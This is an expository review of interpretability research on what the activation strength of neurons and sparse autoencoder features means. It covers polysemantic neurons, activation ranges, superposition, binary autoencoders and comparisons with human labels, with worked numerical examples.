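Many units respond to several unrelated concepts, rather than measuring confidence, amount or resemblance for a single one. Researchers call these units polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how language models work, describes the simpler case of a neuron with one meaning. A neuron stands for "blue" if its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if manipulating it moves the model's output towards or away from blue things.

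Many neurons don't meet this standard. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compares two groups of units in one layer of an image network. One group responds consistently to dog faces. The image patches that most strongly activate the other group form two visually distinct clusters, containing about 54 and 44 per cent of the patches.

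Suppose that a hidden unit responds to both human faces and the fronts of cars, and that 1,000 pictures give it an activation close to 0.7. Of these, 200 show a face, 500 show the front of a car, and 300 show neither. The probability of a face is 0.2 and the probability of a car is 0.5. The activation matches the probability of "a face or the front of a car", so the unit is calibrated for that statement. But this is an odd combination, and a later unit that detects people can't rely on the activation. If 100 of the pictures showed a face, 600 showed a car, and 300 still showed neither, the activation would remain calibrated for the combined statement, but the probability of a face would be only 0.1.

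This is another case of univariance, in which the possible causes are different concepts. Other units can help distinguish these concepts. *DUNE* (2026) separates them by grouping the unit's activations according to which earlier units produced them.

### How one number comes to carry several concepts

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* uses simple algebra to explain part of the problem. Suppose a network describes each word with three numbers and represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). Each number has one meaning. Rotating this arrangement and reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights doesn't change the network's output, as long as no activation function is applied in between. A 45-degree rotation of the first two axes turns "noun" into (0.71, 0.71, 0) and "singular" into (−0.71, 0.71, 0).

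The second number is now 0.71 for a plural noun or a singular verb, and 1.41 for a singular noun. A value halfway up the scale therefore means that the word has exactly one of two properties, being singular or being a noun, and not that either property is uncertain.

An activation function such as the ReLU acts on each number separately, which makes a network somewhat more likely to keep a concept in a single unit, though polysemantic units still occur. In the next study, the "neurons" are the components of the list of numbers that one layer of a language model passes to the next. No activation function acts directly on these components, so there is less reason to expect a concept to stay in one of them. They can also be negative.

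### Bell curves for different kinds of news

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that a polysemantic neuron represents each of its concepts with a different range of activations. They studied the language models BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. The concepts were the categories in five collections of labelled texts, including positive and negative film reviews, six emotions, and 14 types of encyclopedia article. The collection they examined most closely, AG-News, contains news about the world, sport, business, and science and technology.

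For each neuron, the researchers collected its activations on the texts in one category at a time, and the values formed roughly bell-shaped curves. In every collection, at least 91 per cent of Llama's neurons passed a test that allowed the cumulative distribution to differ from a true bell curve's by up to 10 percentage points. A neuron's curves for different categories often had different averages.

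A bell-shaped distribution alone is weak evidence that a neuron represents a category. A sum of many small influences tends to have this shape whatever it measures, and a neuron unrelated to the news topic could have four identical bell curves. The important claim is that the curves are centered at different activation values and overlap little.

Haider and colleagues illustrate this with neuron 1525 in Llama, which they associate mainly with science and technology. They looked at texts from the middle and both ends of its activation range for that category. Texts near the average were about computer chips. Those near the upper end included business themes, as in stories about the price of a Wi-Fi subscription and a phone company's shares in Tokyo. Near the lower end, they found elements of sport and world news, including in stories about genetically altered mice that could run for hours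 and soldiers overseas voting by e-mail.

These examples are suggestive at best. Another language model, Gemini Pro, picked out the themes and keywords already knowing the category names and which part of the range each text came from. One text at the "world and sport" end is about an IBM supercomputer beating a Japanese machine's speed record, a story most readers would call technology news.

### Removing one range at a time

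A stronger test is to remove a range of activations and see what the model can no longer do. Haider and colleagues defined a neuron's range for a category as its average activation for that category plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers about 99 per cent of a bell curve. They set a neuron's activation to 0 only if it fell within the range for the target category. For comparison, they set the same neurons to 0 for every text. Both interventions acted on 30 per cent of the neurons in the chosen layer for Llama and 50 per cent for GPT-2.

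The table gives the resulting falls in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Target category, whole neurons | Target category, range only | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
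| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Removing the range harmed performance on the target category about as much as removing the whole neurons, and it harmed the other categories less. In BERT, though, neither method reduced accuracy on the other categories. Removing the range also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text. When the target was a news category, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 after removing the range and to 12.8 after removing whole neurons.

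Much of this follows from the design. The range contains nearly all the target category's activations, so the two interventions are almost identical for those texts. For other texts, removing a range changes at most as many activations as the other intervention does. Less harm to other categories therefore shows that their activations sometimes fall outside the target's range, which would be true of any distributions with somewhat different averages.

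In Llama, removing one range lowered accuracy on the other categories by 48 to 66 points. Accuracy would have barely changed if the ranges hardly overlapped. GPT-2's confidence on news is also an exception. Removing a range lowered the probability it gave to the correct answer in the other categories by an average of 22.3 points, compared with 16.3 points when whole neurons were removed.

### How much the curves overlap

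In the appendix to *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues measure the overlap directly. For each neuron, they compare every pair of categories within a collection, using a figure based on the ranking score (the area under the ROC curve). The table shows how many comparisons had each degree of overlap.

| Model and texts | Overlap below 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
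| BERT, encyclopedia | 85.9% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| BERT, news | 52.3% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 66.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2, news | 22.9% | 27.0% | 25.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 26.8% | 25.4% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama, news | 17.9% | 26.5% | 27.5% | 28.1% |
| Llama, emotions | 4.4% | 19.7% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

Haider and colleagues report "minimal overlap" in their summary. This fairly describes BERT on encyclopedia articles, but in Llama the overlap was above 50 per cent in more than half of the comparisons on news and three quarters of those on emotions. They acknowledge among their limitations that the distributions still partly overlap. The plots of individual neurons show better separation for the highest-ranked ones, so the claim may suit those neurons more than the rest.

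BERT and GPT-2, unlike Llama, had also received extra training on the categories, which would tend to push the curves apart near the output. For Llama, the researchers kept only texts that the model had classified correctly, which removed many of the ambiguous texts that would have fallen between the curves. The curves probably overlap more on ordinary texts.

They ranked neurons by the average size of their activation for a category, ignoring its sign, and called a neuron polysemantic if it ranked highly for more than one category. But a neuron whose activation stayed near 10 for every text would rank highly for every category without responding to any of them. More than 60 per cent of GPT-2's top neurons were shared between positive and negative film reviews, but this figure doesn't show how many of them responded to either.

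A follow-up study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), used a measure that avoids this difficulty. It scored how far apart a neuron's curves for different concepts lie, from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that never overlap. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average score across neurons was between 0.31 and 0.41 on five collections of texts. When all the concepts are equally common, the square of the score is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the activation removes. A neuron with an average score would remove only 9 to 16 per cent of that uncertainty.

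### Separate codes or one scale?

Even well-separated curves wouldn't show that a neuron stores several concepts in several ranges. Suppose that a neuron measures a single quantity, such as how much a text has to do with money. Sports reports might have an average activation of 1, technology news 2 and business news 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the three kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

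| Activation | Sport | Technology | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Below 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | Below 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

This neuron's activation is ordinary graded evidence that counts more towards business and against sport as it rises. Technology texts have their own range in the middle, similar to the middle range that neuron 1525 seems to have. They fall there because they have a moderate amount of the quantity the activation measures, and this neuron has no separate code for technology.

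The network needs no special machinery to use such a neuron either. If *x* is the activation, its output layer can give each category a score:

sport: 4*x* − 2

technology: 8*x* − 8

business: 12*x* − 18

At *x* = 2 the scores are 6, 8 and 6, and the softmax function turns them into the probabilities in the table. Each category has one weight and one bias, as in any output layer, yet technology is the most probable category only at middle values of *x*. Graded evidence would therefore produce the bell-shaped curves with different averages that Haider and colleagues found.

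A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by writing technology stories that contain more and more about prices and shares. If the neuron measures one quantity, its activation should climb steadily into the business range even though each story is still clearly about technology. The stories at the upper end of neuron 1525's range, which mention subscription prices and a stock exchange, fit this pattern a little, but three stories are too few to settle the question.

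Neither account supports reading the activation as confidence in technology. The probability of technology is the same at 1.5 and 2.5, and above 2 it falls as the activation rises. An observer can still calculate each concept's probability from the activation, and Fereidouni and colleagues do this in the follow-up study to remove concepts from a model. They apply Bayes' rule to each activation, treating all concepts as equally common, and reduce the activation in proportion to the probability of the unwanted concept. In the example, removing technology would halve an activation of 2.5. This method caused the smallest rise in perplexity of those they compared, which suggests that scaling by probability works better than removing a fixed range of activations.

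### Five ranges in an image network

In some vision units, different activation strengths are evidence of unrelated concepts. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, studied a network trained to recognise places. They used clustering to divide each unit's activations above 0 into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", that best matched the parts of the pictures where the unit's activation fell in that range.

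The lowest range usually had no specific meaning. In 93 per cent of the units the researchers checked, its label was a mixture of colours and very general concepts, such as "black or blue or grey". The share fell to 37 per cent in the second range and almost to zero in the upper three. The same labels appeared when the researchers applied the method to untrained networks, so they treated these labels as what the search returns when activations are random. A slight activation in such a unit is therefore closer to noise than to a small amount of confidence.

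Above that level, the units varied. Unit 455 responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose, which would fit a unit that measures resemblance to a typical street. Unit 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. Those three share no obvious single quantity, so a higher activation doesn't appear to mean more of anything.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic over the full range of activations. Earlier researchers, looking only at the highest activations, had found 31 per cent. Part of the increase comes from reading five labels per unit instead of one. If each label had an independent 31 per cent chance of bringing in something unrelated, 84 per cent of units would have at least one such label. La Rosa and colleagues also point out that the judgements were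 subjective. The labels fitted loosely too, averaging only 0.09 on Network Dissection's measure of overlap in the highest activation range.

However, the network does use the intermediate activations. Masking any of the three middle ranges changed between 11.6 and 12.9 per cent of its predictions, compared with 13.8 per cent for the highest range and 9.7 per cent for the lowest.

### What the strongest examples leave out

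Researchers usually name a unit after the inputs that activate it most strongly. If the unit responds to something else when it activates weakly, the name will be wrong for most of the values that someone might read as partial confidence.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly matter. They took ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and set each of its neurons to 0 in turn. For every picture, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and error. They then ranked the pictures by the neuron's original activation and added up the changes, starting with the highest-ranked picture.

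| Pictures with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The 0.2 per cent of pictures that activate the neuron most strongly have almost eight times the effect they would have if all pictures contributed equally. But one well-known labelling method uses only the top 15 pictures, the first row of the table, and so leaves out more than 99 per cent of the neuron's effect.

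A unit can also respond to a different subject at lower activations. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who had named it from the pictures that activated it most might read a moderate activation as "possibly a ski slope" when the picture clearly showed a dog. Neuron 140 responded to birds across its activation range, but the kind of bird varied with the strength.

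Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concept probabilities. One of their descriptions begins

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled

If the formula held exactly, an activation of 1.3 could mean a probability of 0.47 for a snowmobile, 0.50 for skis or 0.66 for a sled, with the others at 0. Each term would be a confidence, but nobody could recover any of them from the total. The formula doesn't show that the neuron adds up confidences, because Oikarinen and Weng fitted this version to human labels, which are always 0 or 1. Such descriptions predicted what neurons do over their whole range better than earlier ones did, with more than three times the score in a test that replaced real activations with predicted ones.

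A unit's top examples can mislead even when its activation strength doesn't change. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. Among passages from novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing meaning for the neuron.

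The researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But both annotators also found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets for directions that mixed all the neurons in random proportions. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore not evidence that the neuron itself has a meaning.

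Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together, with each collection in its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours, so they resemble one another whether or not the direction measures what they have in common. For most pairs of collections, the range of the ten highest activations in one didn't overlap with that of the ten highest in the other, so an exceptionally high value among novels could be unremarkable among Quora questions.

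Some neurons had a consistent graded meaning. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, though this is still far more than expected by chance.

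The practice has changed slowly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still builds its explanations from the ten sentences with the highest activations and calls this number standard. Ji and colleagues also require a picture's activation to be several times the neuron's median. Raising that multiple from 4 to 12 made little difference to their results, but all these settings select strong activations, so the comparison provides little evidence about weaker ones.

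### When size carries something else

In some cases, the size of an activation has little to do with whether any concept is present. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme example. In many language models, a handful of components have values thousands of times larger than typical ones, and these values stay almost the same whatever the text is about. Setting them to 0 made the models stop working, but fixing them at their average values hardly changed performance. The values have to be large for the models to work, but they act as constants, much like a bias. Reading one of them as high confidence that a concept is present would be a mistake, because the value would be nearly the same for a text without that concept.

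Even ordinary activation sizes aren't comparable between models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* counts a feature as active if its activation ever exceeds a threshold, which is 0.1 for one language model and 100 for another because their activations differ so much in scale.

An activation's size can also record where in a sequence an item occurred. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports that some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, learned to repeat the sequence by storing the item at each position at its own order of magnitude. Decimal numbers work in a similar way. If the first item counts in full, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth, the sequence 4, 7, 2 becomes 4.72. The 7 contributes only 0.7 because it came second, so its smaller contribution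 doesn't indicate lower confidence than for the 4.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes features that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is most active around a particular count and weakens on either side, as curve detectors do around a particular orientation. A feature that peaks at 40 characters might fall to half its maximum at both 30 and 50. Half-strength activation indicates a distance from 40, and only the neighbouring features, which peak at other counts, show the direction. Together, the features may still represent the count quite precisely.

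## Activation strength in sparse autoencoder features

A polysemantic unit's activation is hard to read because the unit responds to several concepts. Researchers try to separate those concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the model they are studying. It represents those activations as a sum of features. There are usually many more features than units, but only a few are active at a time. If each feature responded to a single concept, nobody would mistake a moderate response to one concept for a strong response to another. Researchers would still have to interpret the value itself, and they disagree about whether weak values are worth interpreting.

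### Five concepts in two units

The method assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction and can hold more directions than it has units, an arrangement known as superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, some of which were trained to reconstruct five inputs from two hidden units. When many inputs were active at once, the network represented only the two most important, each with its own direction. When inputs were rarely active, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

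Suppose that the five concepts are a face, a clock, a cactus, an anchor and a violin. The face direction is (1, 0), and its two neighbours on the pentagon are the clock at (0.31, 0.95) and the cactus at (0.31, −0.95). A picture that contains only a face, at strength 2, gives the two units activations of 2 and 0. To find out how much of the clock direction these activations contain, a later unit can multiply each by the matching number in the clock direction and add the results:

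(2 × 0.31) + (0 × 0.95) = 0.62

The picture contains no clock, so the 0.62 is interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines by this same calculation. Two directions interfere if multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products gives anything other than 0, and a larger positive result makes false activations more likely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows that interference gets worse in networks of this type as they pack more concepts into the same units.

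A picture with both a clock and a cactus, each at strength 1, gives the two units activations of 0.62 and 0. A picture with only a face at strength 0.62 gives the same activations, so later layers cannot distinguish the two pictures. This confusion rarely causes errors if clocks and cacti seldom appear together.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer, whose units are the features. If *x* is the list of activations from the model, the activation of feature *i* is

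*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's list of incoming weights, *b*ᵢ is its bias, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding. The output layer then tries to rebuild *x*. Each feature has a direction *d*ᵢ, and the reconstruction is

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + a constant

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

(squared distance between *x* and *x̂*) + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

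The second term is the sparsity penalty. It makes every active feature costly, so the autoencoder uses few of them.

The penalty also lowers the activations of the features that remain. If a single feature is present at strength *s*, its activation should minimise (*s* − *f*)² + *λf*, and the minimum is at *f* = *s* − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 1, a feature at strength 2 gets an activation of 1.5, and a feature at strength 0.4 gets none. An autoencoder can achieve this with a bias of −0.5. If its incoming weights equal the pentagon directions, it gives these values:

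| Feature | Only a face, at strength 2 | A clock and a cactus, each at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Clock | 0.12 | 0 |
| Cactus | 0.12 | 0 |
| Anchor | 0 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 0 |

In the left-hand column, the clock and cactus features are weakly active because the face direction overlaps with theirs. In the right-hand column, the face feature is weakly active without a face, and the two features whose concepts are present are inactive. Training can reduce such errors by tilting the incoming weights away from the directions that interfere most. It can't remove all of them here, because different pictures produce identical activations.

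### A coefficient and its scale

In the equation for *x̂*, a feature's activation multiplies its direction in the sum. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activations as linear weights for combining directions. The training error does not compare an activation with how often a concept is present, so the argument about hidden units applies to these features too. Activations also have no upper limit, so their raw values cannot be read as probabilities.

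The scale is also a matter of convention, because a feature, like any ReLU unit, can be rescaled without changing the output. Without a constraint, training would avoid the penalty on activations by making them tiny and the directions long. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave every direction a length of 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, allowed any length but multiplied each activation by the length of its direction before penalising or reporting it.

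Templeton and colleagues also rescaled the model's own activations before training, so that their average squared length equalled the number of values in the list. For a list of 4,096 values, the typical length would be 64. A team that rescaled the same list to a length of 1, and adjusted the penalty to match, would get feature activations 64 times smaller. An activation of 5 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scaling convention. There is also no single correct set of directions to measure against. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory, warns against treating a sparse autoencoder's features as the unique ones in a network.

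Chris Olah, a co-author of both Anthropic studies, wrote in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if multiplying a feature by a number changes its intensity but not its meaning. In the pentagon, (2, 0) represents a more intense face than (1, 0), while a vector in a different direction represents something else.

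Olah does not specify what a feature's intensity measures. For a face feature, it could be the face's size, its importance in the picture or the strength of the evidence for it. Olah also distinguishes linearity from the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. If the days of the week lay on a circle, a feature for Tuesday could be at half strength because the day mattered little in the text, or because the text was about a time 60 degrees further around the circle. He was not confident that any of these definitions would last.

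*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses features to find patterns in collections of documents, records by default only whether each feature is present, on the grounds that its magnitude isn't yet well understood. Averaging these records estimates how common a concept is in the collection. This average is a probability, but it applies to the collection rather than to any one document, and it is correct only if the feature is on exactly when the concept is present.

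### How specificity changes with strength

Bricken and colleagues measured how often a concept was present when a feature was active, for a few features of a single-layer language model. They chose concepts that a computer program could recognise automatically, such as Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training data, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one feature was active. This share rose with activation strength, from 25 per cent when the feature was barely active to 98 per cent when its activation was above 5.

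Even a weak activation was good evidence of Arabic, although these figures make the feature look unreliable at low strengths. It raised the probability of Arabic from 0.13 per cent to 25 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 250. For activations above 5, the ratio was nearly 40,000. If half the tokens in a collection were Arabic, a token that weakly activated the feature would therefore be Arabic more than 99 per cent of the time, provided that the non-Arabic half resembled the original non-Arabic text.

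Some apparent false alarms were errors in the test. A feature for DNA sequences often responded weakly where the recognition program found no DNA. When Bricken and colleagues checked a sample of these disagreements, the feature was right in all but two. For example, the program had rejected sequences because they contained a space.

The researchers also checked how activation strength affects the model's output. In a one-layer model, a feature contributes to the scores of possible next tokens in proportion to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. An activation of 6 raises the scores of Arabic characters about twice as much as an activation of 3. Because softmax turns differences in scores into differences in log odds, the activation serves roughly as an amount of evidence about the next token. This isn't the same as confidence that the text so far is Arabic.

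To look beyond hand-picked features, Bricken and colleagues divided the activation range of each feature and neuron into 11 equal intervals, from 0 to its maximum. A member of the team, who didn't know which were features and which were neurons, scored 412 intervals by how well their examples fitted a single explanation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Within features, examples from the stronger intervals fitted the explanation better. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a learned direction might lie at a slight angle to the one the model uses, which would cause errors mainly at low activations.

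In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activating passages for each of four features. The strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker activations included some on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

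Templeton and colleagues listed several possible reasons without choosing between them. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence. A feature might also respond most to central examples of a concept and less to related ideas, in which case strength would reflect resemblance to the concept. Other possibilities were interference, a poorly trained autoencoder and a label that doesn't quite fit.

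Resemblance explains the examples better than confidence does. A passage that names a different bridge is clearly about that bridge, so confidence that the Golden Gate Bridge is present should be near 0. However, a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at any token can reflect only the text so far. After "the famous bridge in San Francisco", some uncertainty would be reasonable. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing weak activations on ambiguous passages with those on clear passages about something similar.

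### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues did not expect very weak activations to mean much. They had found that rounding small values down to 0 could make features more specific without greatly harming the reconstruction, and they argued that large activations have the most influence on the model.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by a researcher who trains sparse autoencoders, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. By Anthropic's ratings, the median passage that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimated from a graph that the label fits fewer than 10 per cent of the feature's activations. Drawing examples from equal intervals of strength hides how rarely the label fits, because most activations fall into the lowest intervals.

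According to the critique, this matters in practice because someone might want to shut a system down whenever its "code error" feature is active. If the feature often responds weakly to correct code, this rule would cause many false alarms, and a higher threshold would let some real errors through.

One of the critic's collaborators agreed that the strongest examples shouldn't define a feature, but replied that each activation should be weighted by its size. Suppose a feature has 90 activations of 0.5 on irrelevant passages and 10 activations of 8 on relevant ones. Only 10 per cent of its activations fit the label, but they supply 64 per cent of the total activation (80 of 125). The count matters to someone who reads a single activation as a sign of the concept, while the weighted figure better reflects the feature's overall contribution to the reconstruction.

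The collaborator added that weak activations have some effect, and that a model may use them in computations that the label doesn't describe. If a feature combines "Golden Gate Bridge" with "positive sentiment", a researcher who knows only about the bridge will understand the feature's high values but not its low ones.

A large effect doesn't guarantee that a feature is meaningful either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in models with the nearly constant massive activations described earlier, the features whose removal does the most damage often only rebuild the single dominant component. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start tends to produce different features of this kind.

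In August 2024, Anthropic published two tests of interpretability in another edition of *Circuits Updates*, one of which allows for both ways of counting. The researchers had noticed that a "flower" feature, for example, might respond to a description of one flower but not another. In the contrastive test, a language model writes pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or the placebo effect. The researchers look for features that are active for only one sentence in a pair. They then show a language model other examples that activate the feature and ask it to pick which of the two sentences activated it.

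The raw score is the share of correct answers, so a barely active feature counts as much as a strongly active one. The weighted score weights each answer by the feature's activation as a share of its maximum. Suppose the model gets 9 of 10 pairs right when the activation is 80 per cent of the maximum, and 5 of 10 when it is 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The raw score is 70 per cent, but the weighted score is 86 per cent. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that weak activations fit the feature's apparent meaning less well.

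In the other test, the sort test, the model sees the strongest examples of two features and picks which feature a further example is more likely to activate. This measures how well a feature's meaning at its strongest activations predicts its other activations. Neither test measures whether an activation twice as strong means twice as much of anything or makes the concept more probable, so a feature whose activations were only ever on or off could pass both.

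### Forcing features to be on or off

If weak activations are the least interpretable part of a feature, removing the difference between weak and strong activations might make features easier to interpret. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* because they suspected that the exact strength of each feature's activation contained uninterpretable information.

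A sparse autoencoder that keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to 0 can be made binary by adding a step that turns every remaining positive activation into 1. Since a step has no useful slope, training uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. Each feature then adds either its whole direction or nothing to the reconstruction. If a feature would otherwise have strengths of 1 and 3 equally often, the best fixed contribution is 2, which is wrong by 1 every time.

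Most of their experiments used transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but predict the output of one part of a model from its input. They trained binary and graded versions on two small language models, with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For each version, they sampled 100 features from each of four layers. Another language model explained each feature using examples across its range of activation strengths, then used the explanation to predict which new passages activated the feature.

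One graded feature in the smaller model was less specific at weaker activations. In the top 70% of its activations, it responded to explanatory notes in Python code. In the bottom 30%, it also responded to a wide range of ordinary text.

When every feature counted equally, the binary versions were at least as interpretable as the graded ones in every layer and at every value of *k* tested on the smaller model. However, they were worse at reconstruction, and the model's prediction error rose more when they replaced the original part. They also had more features that were active extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, whereas no graded feature was active on more than 10 per cent.

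These frequent features change the result of the comparison. A feature active on half of all tokens accounts for 5,000 times as many activations as one active on one token in 10,000. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature's score by how often it was active, the graded versions scored slightly higher than the binary ones. They concluded that they couldn't recommend binary features for most purposes.

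The larger model gave a different result. The table shows its scores, where 1 is perfect. The language model judged whole passages in the detection task and highlighted tokens in the fuzzing task.

| Score | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all features equal | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Detection, all features equal | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

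On the larger model, the binary version stayed ahead even after weighting, but Quirke and colleagues trained each version only once, compared with three times on the smaller model. The slight advantage for graded features may not hold for larger models.

High scores could also overstate how well an explanation fit. One binary feature had a perfect score for the explanation "the verb 'search' or its variants", yet it did not activate on several other occurrences of those words, sometimes within the same passages. The scoring missed this because it compared activating passages with random ones, which rarely contain "search".

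The increase in reconstruction error shows that the exact strengths carried information. Quirke and colleagues think that the binary versions moved some of it into the very frequent features, and they suspect that some polysemanticity will always reappear somewhere. These results don't show whether the information was confidence, the amount of something, a mixture of concepts or a correction for interference. Quirke and colleagues suggest combining continuous and binary features in future, because each kind suits different concepts.

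*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* gives some evidence that frequent, meaningless features can be avoided. Its training method also produces on/off features, but it penalises features that are active for many inputs and pairs of features that vary together. The paper reports that this avoided very frequent features and gave more interpretable ones than any other method it compared. It used its own measure of interpretability, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of Quirke and colleagues. The method still loses information by rounding, and the paper proposes recovering some of it by combining several on/off units into one graded value.

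### Comparing features with human labels

Studies that compare features with human labels differ on whether activation strength is useful. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used image models and two sets of labelled photographs, one of birds with labels such as "striped breast" and one of everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. For each label, their method finds up to three features that together are active on the pictures with that label, counting any activation above 0 as active.

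On the everyday scenes, a standard method that uses the graded activations did about as well as the binary method for small and medium-sized autoencoders but worse for the largest. On the birds, the graded method did barely better than it would have with an untrained autoencoder and clearly worse than the binary method.

Klotz and colleagues then edited pictures to change one thing, such as by removing an umbrella or making a bird's plain belly striped. They checked whether the features they had matched to the changed label switched on or off as they should. The features the binary method had chosen did better in both sets of pictures, at almost every autoencoder size.

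This is good evidence that the on/off pattern is enough to find features for yes-or-no labels, but the comparison favours the binary method because the labels and the edit test were also yes-or-no. If removing an umbrella lowered a feature from 5 to 0.5, the test would register no change. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to penalise features whose strength distinguishes between several concepts, because they consider such features insufficiently separated.

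Fereidouni and colleagues kept the graded values. On their separability score, sparse autoencoder features did much better than the ordinary neurons of Gemma-2-2B.

| Collection of texts | Ordinary neurons | About 16,000 features | About 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
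| Names of people, places and so on | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

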